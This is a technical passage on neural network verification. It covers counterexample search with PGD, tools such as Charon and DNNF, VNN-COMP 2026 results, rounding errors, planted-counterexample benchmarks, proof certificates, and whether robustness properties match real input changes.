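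Charon uses the result of an attack even when the attack fails. A low margin at x* suggests that the proof will need more precise bounds, and the position of x* helps determine where to cut the region. Charon makes both choices with a rule that also depends on the region's size and the network's steepness at x*. Anderson and colleagues tuned this rule on 12 ACAS Xu properties and then used it unchanged on networks for MNIST and CIFAR images.

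One experiment compared Charon with Reluplex and with ReluVal, which refines interval bounds but has no separate search for counterexamples. In each of the 585 queries, every pixel above a certain brightness could become brighter, up to white, while the others stayed fixed. Within 1,000 seconds per query, Charon found counterexamples for 123 queries, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none. Overall, Charon solved 2.6 times as many queries as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon's bounds and splitting rule differ from those of the other tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from PGD. But the difference in counterexamples found is strong evidence that a proof search alone can be a poor way to find violations.

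Repeated attacks don't guarantee that Charon will finish. PGD may miss a violation however small the region around it becomes, and no sound bound can prove that a region containing one is safe, so Charon could keep splitting regions forever. Anderson and colleagues therefore let Charon stop at any input whose margin is at most a small positive number δ. Under mild assumptions, this guarantees that Charon finishes, but the input it returns may still be correctly classified. For example, if δ is 0.001 and the margin at x* is 0.0005, Charon can return x* even though the network classifies it correctly. Running x* through the network once shows whether it is a real counterexample.

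### Deciding what to search first

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a verifier that checks the wrong classes one at a time may go through 98 safe ones before reaching the one with a counterexample. Eager falsification, which Xingwu Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks the classes most likely to give a counterexample first. This doesn't save time on a robust image, because a proof has to cover all 99 wrong classes.

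Ranking classes by their current logits alone can give the wrong order. In the earlier three-class example, the nearest violation involved the class with the lowest logit at the reference input. A better ranking also uses bounds on how far each logit could move within the perturbation set.

CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses bounds to shrink the set of inputs it has to search. It repeatedly computes a region that must contain any unsafe inputs and discards the rest. An attack could then concentrate on the inputs that remain, and if none remain, CORA has proven the property.

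Other work speeds up the proof search. In ordinary branch and bound, a verifier fixes one ReLU at a time and computes a new bound after each choice. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound usually rises along a path of splits until it becomes positive, so a verifier can skip ahead to find where that happens. Their program, BMiner, fixes several ReLUs at once, increases the jump until it reaches a provable case, and then searches backwards for the first one.

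Suppose a path becomes provable after 21 splits. Checking every depth requires computing 21 bounds. Checking depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 requires six, and a binary search between 16 and 32 requires four more. The verifier must still handle the cases on other paths, so the overall saving is smaller. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries, Ren and colleagues reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

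The shortcut relies on the bound rising steadily, which α,β-CROWN doesn't guarantee because it optimises its bounds separately for each case. On four of the five networks tested, more than 97 per cent of paths had no drop in the bound. On the fifth, an MNIST network, 72.3 per cent had none, although most of the drops were brief. A drop can make the search less efficient, but it doesn't make a positive bound invalid.

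### Turning other properties into robustness queries

Standard attacks take a classifier, a reference input and a distance ε. Many verification queries have none of these. For example, an ACAS Xu query may check whether a network ever gives a certain score for an aircraft position within a large region. In 2021, David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer introduced DNNF, a tool that rewrites such queries as robustness queries so that standard attacks can work on them.

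A distance and an angle have different units and ranges, so a single ε doesn't suit both. DNNF's first change is to add a layer in front of the network that rescales numbers between 0 and 1 to the range of each corresponding input. The allowed region is then all points within ℓ∞ distance ½ of the point whose coordinates are all ½.

The second change is at the output. The toy network from *Reluplex* has an output y that equals its input v when v is between 0 and 1. To search for an output between 0.5 and 1, we can add a layer that computes

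s = ReLU(0.5 − y) + ReLU(y − 1)

The first term measures how far y falls short of 0.5, and the second how far it exceeds 1. Their sum, s, is zero exactly when y meets both conditions. We can treat s as the logit of a class called "no violation" and give a second class, "violation", a constant logit of 0. The margin of the first class is then s, so an input that reduces s to zero is a counterexample.

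Starting at v = 0.2, where s = 0.3, PGD takes three steps of 0.1 to reach v = 0.5, where s = 0. If the query instead requires an output of at least 1.5, the sum becomes ReLU(1.5 − y). PGD can reduce this only to 0.5, at v = 1. That is the true minimum, but PGD's failure to go lower doesn't prove it. With the translation, attacks can search for violations of more properties, but they still can't prove that those properties hold.

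When a specification contains several alternatives joined by "or", DNNF creates a separate robustness query for each. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, combines them into one network. Agate entered the 2026 competition as an early implementation, and Ladner and colleagues say it still had a bug in the part that writes out counterexamples.

### Checking attacks against exact answers

A complete verifier can directly test an attack. If the best adversarial example an attack finds is at distance 0.10, bisecting below that distance with the verifier shows how far 0.10 is from the true robust radius.

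In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill used Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They worked with a small MNIST network because Reluplex couldn't handle a large one. The method can test defences as well as attacks. If attacks find only more distant examples after adversarial training, the training may have moved the nearest examples away, or it may only have made them harder to find. Exact distances show which happened. In this experiment, adversarial training increased the minimum distance by a factor of 4.2.

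An attack that slightly overestimates the radius may still give the right answer at most values of ε. If the true radius is 0.09 and the attack's nearest example is at 0.10, the attack misses a violation only when ε lies between those numbers. The share of test images it misses therefore depends on how many have radii just below ε. PGD also did worst on such images in the MNIST experiments of Tjeng and colleagues.

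Tjeng and colleagues also found more adversarial examples with their verifier than with a strong gradient attack across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Bastani and colleagues had found more than five times as many on MNIST with their method as with the attack they compared it to, but that attack was older, and neither the method nor the attack was a complete search.

Exact tests like these cover only networks and images on which the verifier finishes. An attack that nearly reaches the minimum on a small MNIST network may do worse on a larger one, where nobody can calculate the minimum.

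### Counterexamples and proofs in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 allows a broader, though less exact, comparison. Its main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to see how well basic methods perform. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

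SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 27 per cent as many proofs. The first figure is high partly because of one benchmark, SafeNLP, which tests small networks that classify sentences after a language model has converted each sentence into 30 numbers. Both tools found 662 counterexamples there. On the other 23 benchmarks together, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520, which lowers the share to 66 per cent.

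However, most of the remaining difference has little to do with ordinary image classifiers. Of the 175 counterexamples by which SuperSimple trailed, 95 were in six benchmarks for which it has no recorded results. Another 45 were in a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from PGD, and 16 were in networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. ACAS Xu accounts for nine, a power-grid benchmark for six, and image classifiers for the other four.

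The table covers the four benchmarks where both tools have results on the local robustness of image classifiers. The CORA benchmark, which the developers of the CORA verifier proposed, uses networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Benchmark | Queries | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
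| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| CORA | 180 | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| Certified training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 640 | 205 | 209 | 21 | 318 |

On these images, PGD found almost as many counterexamples as the best verifier, but nearly all the proofs required more than simple bounds. The comparison exaggerates the gap in proofs, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple's zeros there don't mean that simple bounds fail on all such images. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN had one. On a malware benchmark that is easier to prove, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries.

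The counterexample totals may also overstate the share of adversarial examples that PGD finds. Verifiers use attacks in their own search, so the violations they report are more likely to be ones that attacks can find. α,β-CROWN left 113 of the 640 image queries undecided, and some of those may contain adversarial examples that no tool has found.

### When gradients and sampling differ

The NNV team also entered a newer tool, n2v, which searches with PGD instead of NNV's simulated samples. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, NNV found 645 counterexamples and n2v found 644. On CIFAR-100, with 3,072 inputs, NNV found 12 and n2v found 32. On TinyImageNet, with 9,408 inputs, NNV found 10 and n2v found 35. The tools differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if gradients matter more as the number of inputs grows.

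Gradients are less of an advantage when a network has few inputs. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, spreading sample points evenly over the input region and then searching around the most promising ones. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples, while SuperSimple found 38 with PGD.

Gradients can also be useless on a large network. One benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only −1 or 1, so a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is zero. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, PyRAT found one, and SuperSimple has no recorded results. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. A good search for violations here needs a way to make progress where the gradient is zero, as it does against a defence that rounds the pixels.

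VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, is at the other extreme. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, with perturbations ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a query is.

The choice of queries can also decide the result in advance. In a benchmark on vision transformers, which are image networks that relate distant parts of a picture, the designers removed images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, as well as images that simple bounds could prove robust. α,β-CROWN then proved 123 of the 200 remaining queries, and no tool found a counterexample. This benchmark tests proof methods on difficult images but can't show what share of ordinary images is robust.

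### A verifier written largely by an AI tool

Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, came second. They created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs, and scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6.

Vibecheck combines methods that other verifiers already use, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and bounds with adjustable slopes, although its developers say its branch-and-bound solver may be new. Its result shows that a small team with an AI tool can quickly build a competitive verifier. Bak has worked on neural network verification for years and helps to organise the competition, so the result isn't evidence that a novice could do the same. Many of the benchmarks had also been public since earlier editions, so the team had many examples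 to test against.

### Verified, attacked and true accuracy

To combine attacks and proofs over a test set, we can count images. Verified accuracy counts the images that a verifier proves robust, and attacked accuracy counts those on which a given attack finds no adversarial example. True robust accuracy counts those that really are robust. All three include only correctly classified images, as a share of the whole test set. For the same images, norm and ε,

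verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier certifies only robust images. The second holds because an attack can't find an adversarial example for a robust image.

Suppose a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 test images. An attack finds adversarial examples for another 200, and a verifier proves 500 of the remaining 650 robust. Verified accuracy is 50 per cent and attacked accuracy is 65 per cent, so true robust accuracy lies between them. If the verifier later proves 40 of the 150 undecided images robust and finds counterexamples for 30, the limits become 54 and 62 per cent. The gap between the limits equals the share of images still undecided, provided that we count counterexamples from both the attack and the verifier.

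When a verifier settles every image, the two limits on robust accuracy are equal. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for an MNIST classifier and found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of them, so the classifier's true robust accuracy on that test set is 95.62 per cent. For larger networks, some images usually remain undecided.

### Undecided images after certified training

Certified training should make this gap small, because it uses a verifier's bounds in the loss. The six networks behind the certified-training benchmark used a method called MTL-IBP. It is closely related to CC-IBP, which averages two estimates of the worst lead over a wrong class, but it averages two losses instead:

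(1 − α)·(loss at the input found by PGD) + α·(loss computed from interval bounds)

Training can combine an attack with a verifier's bounds before anyone runs a verification query. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss at the input PGD finds and at most the loss computed from interval bounds. Training lowers a weighted average of these two computed losses, with weight α on the interval-bound loss. If the losses are 0.4 and 2.0 and α is 0.1, the average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.56.

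Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report clean accuracy, verified accuracy and the share of timeouts, but not attacked accuracy. If every query that didn't time out ended in a proof or a counterexample, true robust accuracy can't exceed verified accuracy plus the share of timeouts. The last column of the table gives this upper bound. All numbers are percentages.

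| Data set and ε | Network | Clean | Verified | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
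| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) timed out without an answer. At 1,000 seconds each, they took 832 hours of running time.

Enough images time out to affect which network looks better. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN's verified accuracy within the time limit is almost six points higher for the standard network than for the wide one. But the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent, while the standard network's can be at most 72.62. The ranges of possible robust accuracy also overlap for the other two pairs, so these results don't establish which network is more robust in any of the three comparisons.

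A stronger attack could settle the first comparison. The wide network has 1,433 undecided images. If an attack found adversarial examples for at least 858 of them, the wide network's upper limit would fall below 66.04 per cent, and the standard network would certainly be more robust on this test set. If the attack found only a few, the comparison would remain unsettled, and the verifier would need to prove more images robust to raise the wide network's lower limit.

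The competition used 60 queries from these six networks. To cover a range of difficulty, Kaulen selected ten images for each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. These scores mainly measure progress on difficult images and aren't estimates of verified accuracy, because 36 of the 60 queries had previously taken α,β-CROWN at least 100 seconds or timed out.

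## When is a reported counterexample or proof wrong?

A user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it once, but this doesn't work for a proof. To rely on a proof, the user has to trust the verifier, search for a counterexample with other tools, or have a separate program check the verifier's reasoning.

A reported counterexample can be wrong because the verifier returned an input just outside the perturbation set, miscalculated the logits slightly, or saved the input to a file incorrectly. Rerunning the network on that input exposes these errors. People can detect a false proof only by finding a counterexample or a mistake in the verifier.

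### Rounding

Most proofs assume real numbers, but a running network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in single precision gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has too few digits to represent 16,777,217.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0.8 and 1. One layer adds 16,777,216, the next subtracts the same number, and the margin is the result minus 0.5. In real arithmetic the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3, so a verifier can prove that the classification is correct. In single precision the first addition loses x completely and the margin is −0.5 for every input, so the proof, though correct for the mathematical function, does not hold for the program that people run.

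The order of the operations also matters. If the computer combined the two large numbers first, they would cancel and x would remain. Different machines and software libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different logits on each.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating-point rounding error can invalidate proofs about trained networks. They searched for inputs where the margin is so close to zero that rounding determines the class, and found adversarial examples where a complete verifier had reported robustness. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returns wrong results.

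In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differs radically from what a complete verifier computes. They used the same idea to hide a backdoor (an input pattern that triggers a wrong answer) from the verifier. Slightly changing the weights defeats this attack, but they conjectured that other attacks of this kind are possible.

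Both papers rely on deliberately chosen cases. An error in the sixth decimal place doesn't change the result for an ordinary image whose smallest margin is 0.3. Rounding matters more when the smallest margin is almost zero, or when the person who supplied the network has a reason to deceive the verifier.

A verifier can allow for rounding in its calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in floating-point arithmetic, but their 2026 description limits this to calculations on a CPU. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT ran without a GPU in the 2025 competition. It had one in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all of its 2026 results.

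### How the competition checks counterexamples

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints in this way can turn an unsat query into a sat one.

The two-ReLU network from the worked example has a robust radius of 0.65. At ε = 0.64998 its smallest margin is 0.00004, so a proof of robustness is correct. But the input (0.45, 0.65) has a margin of zero and lies 0.00002 outside the perturbation set. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have accepted it as a counterexample. One tool could then have proven the network robust while another reported this counterexample, and both answers would have counted as correct.

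In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ignored the outputs that tools reported and ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. There were three possible results:

- If the input and the recomputed outputs both meet the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof for that query is wrong.
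- If the input meets it exactly but the outputs miss by up to 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.
- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

Under these rules, (0.45, 0.65) is invalid. The input (0.44998, 0.64998) lies inside the set and misses a tie by 0.00004, so it would earn full points. A proof would too, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but the organisers no longer treat the near miss as a refutation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. Using a fixed version of that program makes the verdict repeatable, but another program might give a different verdict on a borderline input.

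A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Agate had 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while all the other tools together had 180. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes this partly to a bug in how Agate wrote out counterexamples, which he has since fixed. The results on SafeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, fit his explanation. Agate lost points on 661 queries there, and the best verifiers found 662 counterexamples. Agate had probably found nearly all of them and then saved them incorrectly.

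### Proofs that nobody contradicts

A tool has to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but it supplies nothing to support a reported proof. It earns its 10 points for the proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Under this rule, a tool can receive credit for an unsat answer it hasn't proved. SobolBox, the black-box search tool, estimates the range of a network's outputs from the inputs it has tried, and answers unsat if that range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised two of its results. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

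Queries whose answers are known beforehand can catch false proofs. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half with a solution and half without. But a verifier that finds a counterexample quickly never starts its proof search, so an easy counterexample can't reveal a bug in that search. PGD alone found 34 of the 50 counterexamples in this benchmark.

### Planting hidden counterexamples

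Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier then claims a proof for one of these queries, it must have a bug. They built each network as follows:

1. Generate 20 random reference inputs with random labels from two classes. Each input has between 10 and 75 values.
2. For ten of them, pick a random point near a corner of the perturbation set, with every value moved by at least 98 per cent of ε. This is the planted counterexample.
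3. Train the network to misclassify the planted points, while also training it against PGD around all 20 reference inputs.
4. Attack the trained network with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. Keep only the planted counterexamples that neither attack exposes.

The other ten reference inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every query is sat.

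The two goals in step 3 conflict because the network must be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. An ordinary cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the wrong class's lead at the planted point, making the error easier for attacks to find. Zhou and colleagues instead used a loss that drops to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Across four test set-ups, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples per network from 0–1.2 to 5.8–10.

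Training the network on a new perturbation often made it vulnerable again to old ones, so they kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. When they kept only the last ten, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

They trained 26 networks, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers, and planted 260 counterexamples. The networks misclassified all 260, and 206 stayed hidden from both attacks. On two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified input. For the first network, ε was 0.5 and an input had 25 values. If the misclassified region were a box extending 0.00026 in each direction, about one random sample in 10⁸² would land in it.

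### Bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on these queries. They found false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. Both verifiers compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. With a window three pixels wide, for example, it assumed steps of three pixels. When the step was different, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both verifiers claimed to have proven all nine queries when they split units, and some of them when they split the input region. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the bug.

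Because both verifiers used the same library, their agreement was weak evidence that the proofs were right. The competition relies on comparing tools, which works best as a check when the tools share little code. SuperSimple, the PGD baseline from the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in a network with smooth activation functions, and for 19 of the 20 in the vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, the commercial solver, but haven't found the exact cause. The 2024 version reported no false proofs, but it couldn't run on the transformers.

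No verifier claimed a false proof on the fully connected networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, so the known bugs affect particular kinds of layer, though the verifiers may still have bugs on the other networks. Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making both the input region and the limits on each unit too narrow. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until they had narrowed the limits by at least 26 per cent, and one network required about 50 per cent. When they made the verifiers skip random cases instead, false proofs appeared only after the verifiers skipped 38 to 45 per cent of the cases. A verifier with a smaller error probably runs out of time on these hard queries before claiming a result, so the benchmark can miss serious bugs.

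### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of SoundnessBench with two new networks and 60 queries, some of them with counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
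| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN answered all 60 queries, but its one penalty cost as much as 15 correct answers earn, so Vibecheck won this benchmark. These totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's eight penalties are not necessarily eight false proofs.

SuperSimple's PGD found no counterexamples, as intended. But n2v also searches with PGD and found 14, so PGD can find some of the counterexamples with other settings. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found far more, probably because their proof searches examine small regions that PGD misses.

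In the original tests, α,β-CROWN found less than 4 per cent of the hidden counterexamples in convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The 2026 result was much higher, but it isn't directly comparable because the networks were different and the time limit averaged 150 seconds.

Under the 2026 rules, a false proof cost points only if some tool found a valid counterexample, so it went unpenalised if every tool missed the counterexample. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

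### Two claims about vision transformers

The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out the images that PGD could break, and its designers acknowledge that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. Twice, a tool has reported proofs for all of the benchmark's queries.

Zhou and colleagues report that a proof Marabou claimed in 2023 later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing answers gave no reason to doubt the proof. An unsound proof can still have a true conclusion, so the error doesn't show that any of the networks' classifications are vulnerable.

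In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries. α,β-CROWN reported the next most, with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points.

ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. Its much weaker results than α,β-CROWN on other image classifiers are some reason for caution. On CIFAR-100, for example, ACT proved 35 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 127. But a verifier can perform much better on some types of network than on others, and all 200 transformer properties may be true. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the difference, so an error has not been established.

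ACT reports proofs for at least 77 queries that α,β-CROWN didn't prove. A valid counterexample to any of them would show that ACT is wrong. If the properties are all true, no counterexample exists, and confirming ACT's result would take a proof from another sound verifier or a proof that someone can check.

ACT does include one safeguard against bugs. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network stay within the bounds it computed. In the two-ReLU network at ε = 0.5, each ReLU can output at most 0.8. If a verifier computed a limit of 0.6, the input (0.3, 0.5) would expose the mistake, because the first ReLU outputs 0.8 there. This test can find a bug even when the property is true, but it can miss errors that no sample reaches.

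### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof certificate for a separate program to check. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and easier to trust.

The proof for the two-ReLU network at ε = 0.5 makes a short certificate. A counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.1, while x₁ is at most 0.3 and x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The certificate lists the cases and the reason each one is impossible:

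| Case | A counterexample needs | The input limits give |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₂ ≥ 1.1 | h₂ ≤ 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| both active | 2x₁ ≥ 1.1 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every combination of ReLU states and that each row contains a contradiction. For the last row, the certificate only needs to record the multiplier 2 for the limit on x₁. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions to avoid rounding.

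Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They reported that producing certificates for the ACAS Xu networks worked in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach is specific to one verifier and can't check the results of most others.

Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer addressed this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* with a format that different verifiers can produce. It records the tree of ReLU states that the verifier split on, and a separate checker proves again that each final case contains no counterexample. The format leaves out the multipliers, which makes certificates easier for other verifiers to write but gives the checker more work. They tested their checker on 400 queries about 16 networks.

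A certificate grows with the number of cases. For the ACAS Xu property that took Reluplex 1.5 million splits, the certificates could contain about as many final cases in total. Proofs for large image networks are even harder to check, because verifiers often bound thousands of cases at once on a GPU, and a checker must go through every case that the proof relies on.

A valid certificate doesn't rule out errors outside the proof, such as rounding in the running program or a mistake in the specification. VNN-COMP doesn't yet ask for certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for unsat answers as a longer-term goal.

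## What does the property leave out?

The value of a correct proof of local robustness depends on whether the network's answer is right for every input in the perturbation set, and whether the set covers the input changes that will occur in use.

### When the right answer changes

The property assumes that every input in the perturbation set belongs to the same class as the reference input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues built cases where this assumption fails. They changed inputs enough that human labellers assigned a new class, but the network kept its old answer. Some of these changes were within distances at which the networks were provably robust, so the proof guaranteed a wrong answer on those inputs. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples, which change the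 network's answer but not the true class, made networks more prone to this error.

The distances used for MNIST are large enough to make this possible. At ε = 0.4, a white pixel can fall to 0.6 and a black one can rise to 0.4, so an attacker can fade one stroke and draw another. At ε = 0.5, every digit can become the same uniform grey image, so no network can be robust at both a 3 and a 7.

The opposite error is more likely at smaller distances, where a verifier may report a violation even though a person would accept the network's answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image labelled 0 that also looks like a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered version that the network classified as a 6, which is a reasonable answer.

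To count such cases, they ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each data set. Labelling every counterexample by hand would have taken too long, so they used a panel of 9 other classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if at least three of the MNIST classifiers, or four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, predicted it. A counterexample counted as a false positive if the tested network's answer was acceptable for the altered image.

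By this test, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7 per cent) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4 per cent) were false positives. The paper's headline rates of 6.9 and 1.95 per cent match only one network from each data set, at ε = 0.03. For those two networks, the researchers also checked the panel's verdicts by hand. After their corrections, 79 of 695 MNIST counterexamples (11.4 per cent, although the paper states 12.86) and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (5.7 per cent) were false positives. The panel had also erred in the other direction, accepting 13 MNIST answers that a person would reject. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so several panel members may have misclassified some of the same images.

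One remedy is to let the network give any label the panel accepts for the reference image. On the MNIST network checked by hand, this reduced counterexamples only from 695 to 682 and raised proofs from 294 to 307. Ambiguous digits therefore explain very little of that network's fragility.

### Lighting and camera movement

A cloud passing over a runway might darken every pixel by 0.3. A perturbation set with ε = 0.05 excludes this change. Raising ε to 0.3 would include it, but also many noise patterns that no cloud could produce. A better approach is to use the amount of darkening as the network's input.

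Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for a prototype from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and sorts 32 × 32 grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. To model brightness, they put a new layer in front of the network that computes

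xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β

The reference image x₀ is fixed, so the only free input is b. For contrast, the layer computes

xᵢ = μ + c·(x₀ᵢ − μ), with 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ

where μ is a fixed mean pixel value of 0.2585. Both formulas are linear in the free input, so an ordinary verifier can handle the extended network. They used Marabou, which gave these results for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours:

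| Allowed change | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 in each pixel | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
| Noise up to 0.1 in each pixel | 14 | 829 | 254 |

For contrast changes of up to 50 per cent, Marabou proved 839 of the 1,145 images robust and found violations for the other 306.

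Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise, because weather and time of day are hard to predict. But the comparison favours brightness, because a brightness change has one free number and noise has 1,024. These queries also test the worst possible noise pattern, which a camera's random noise would almost never match.

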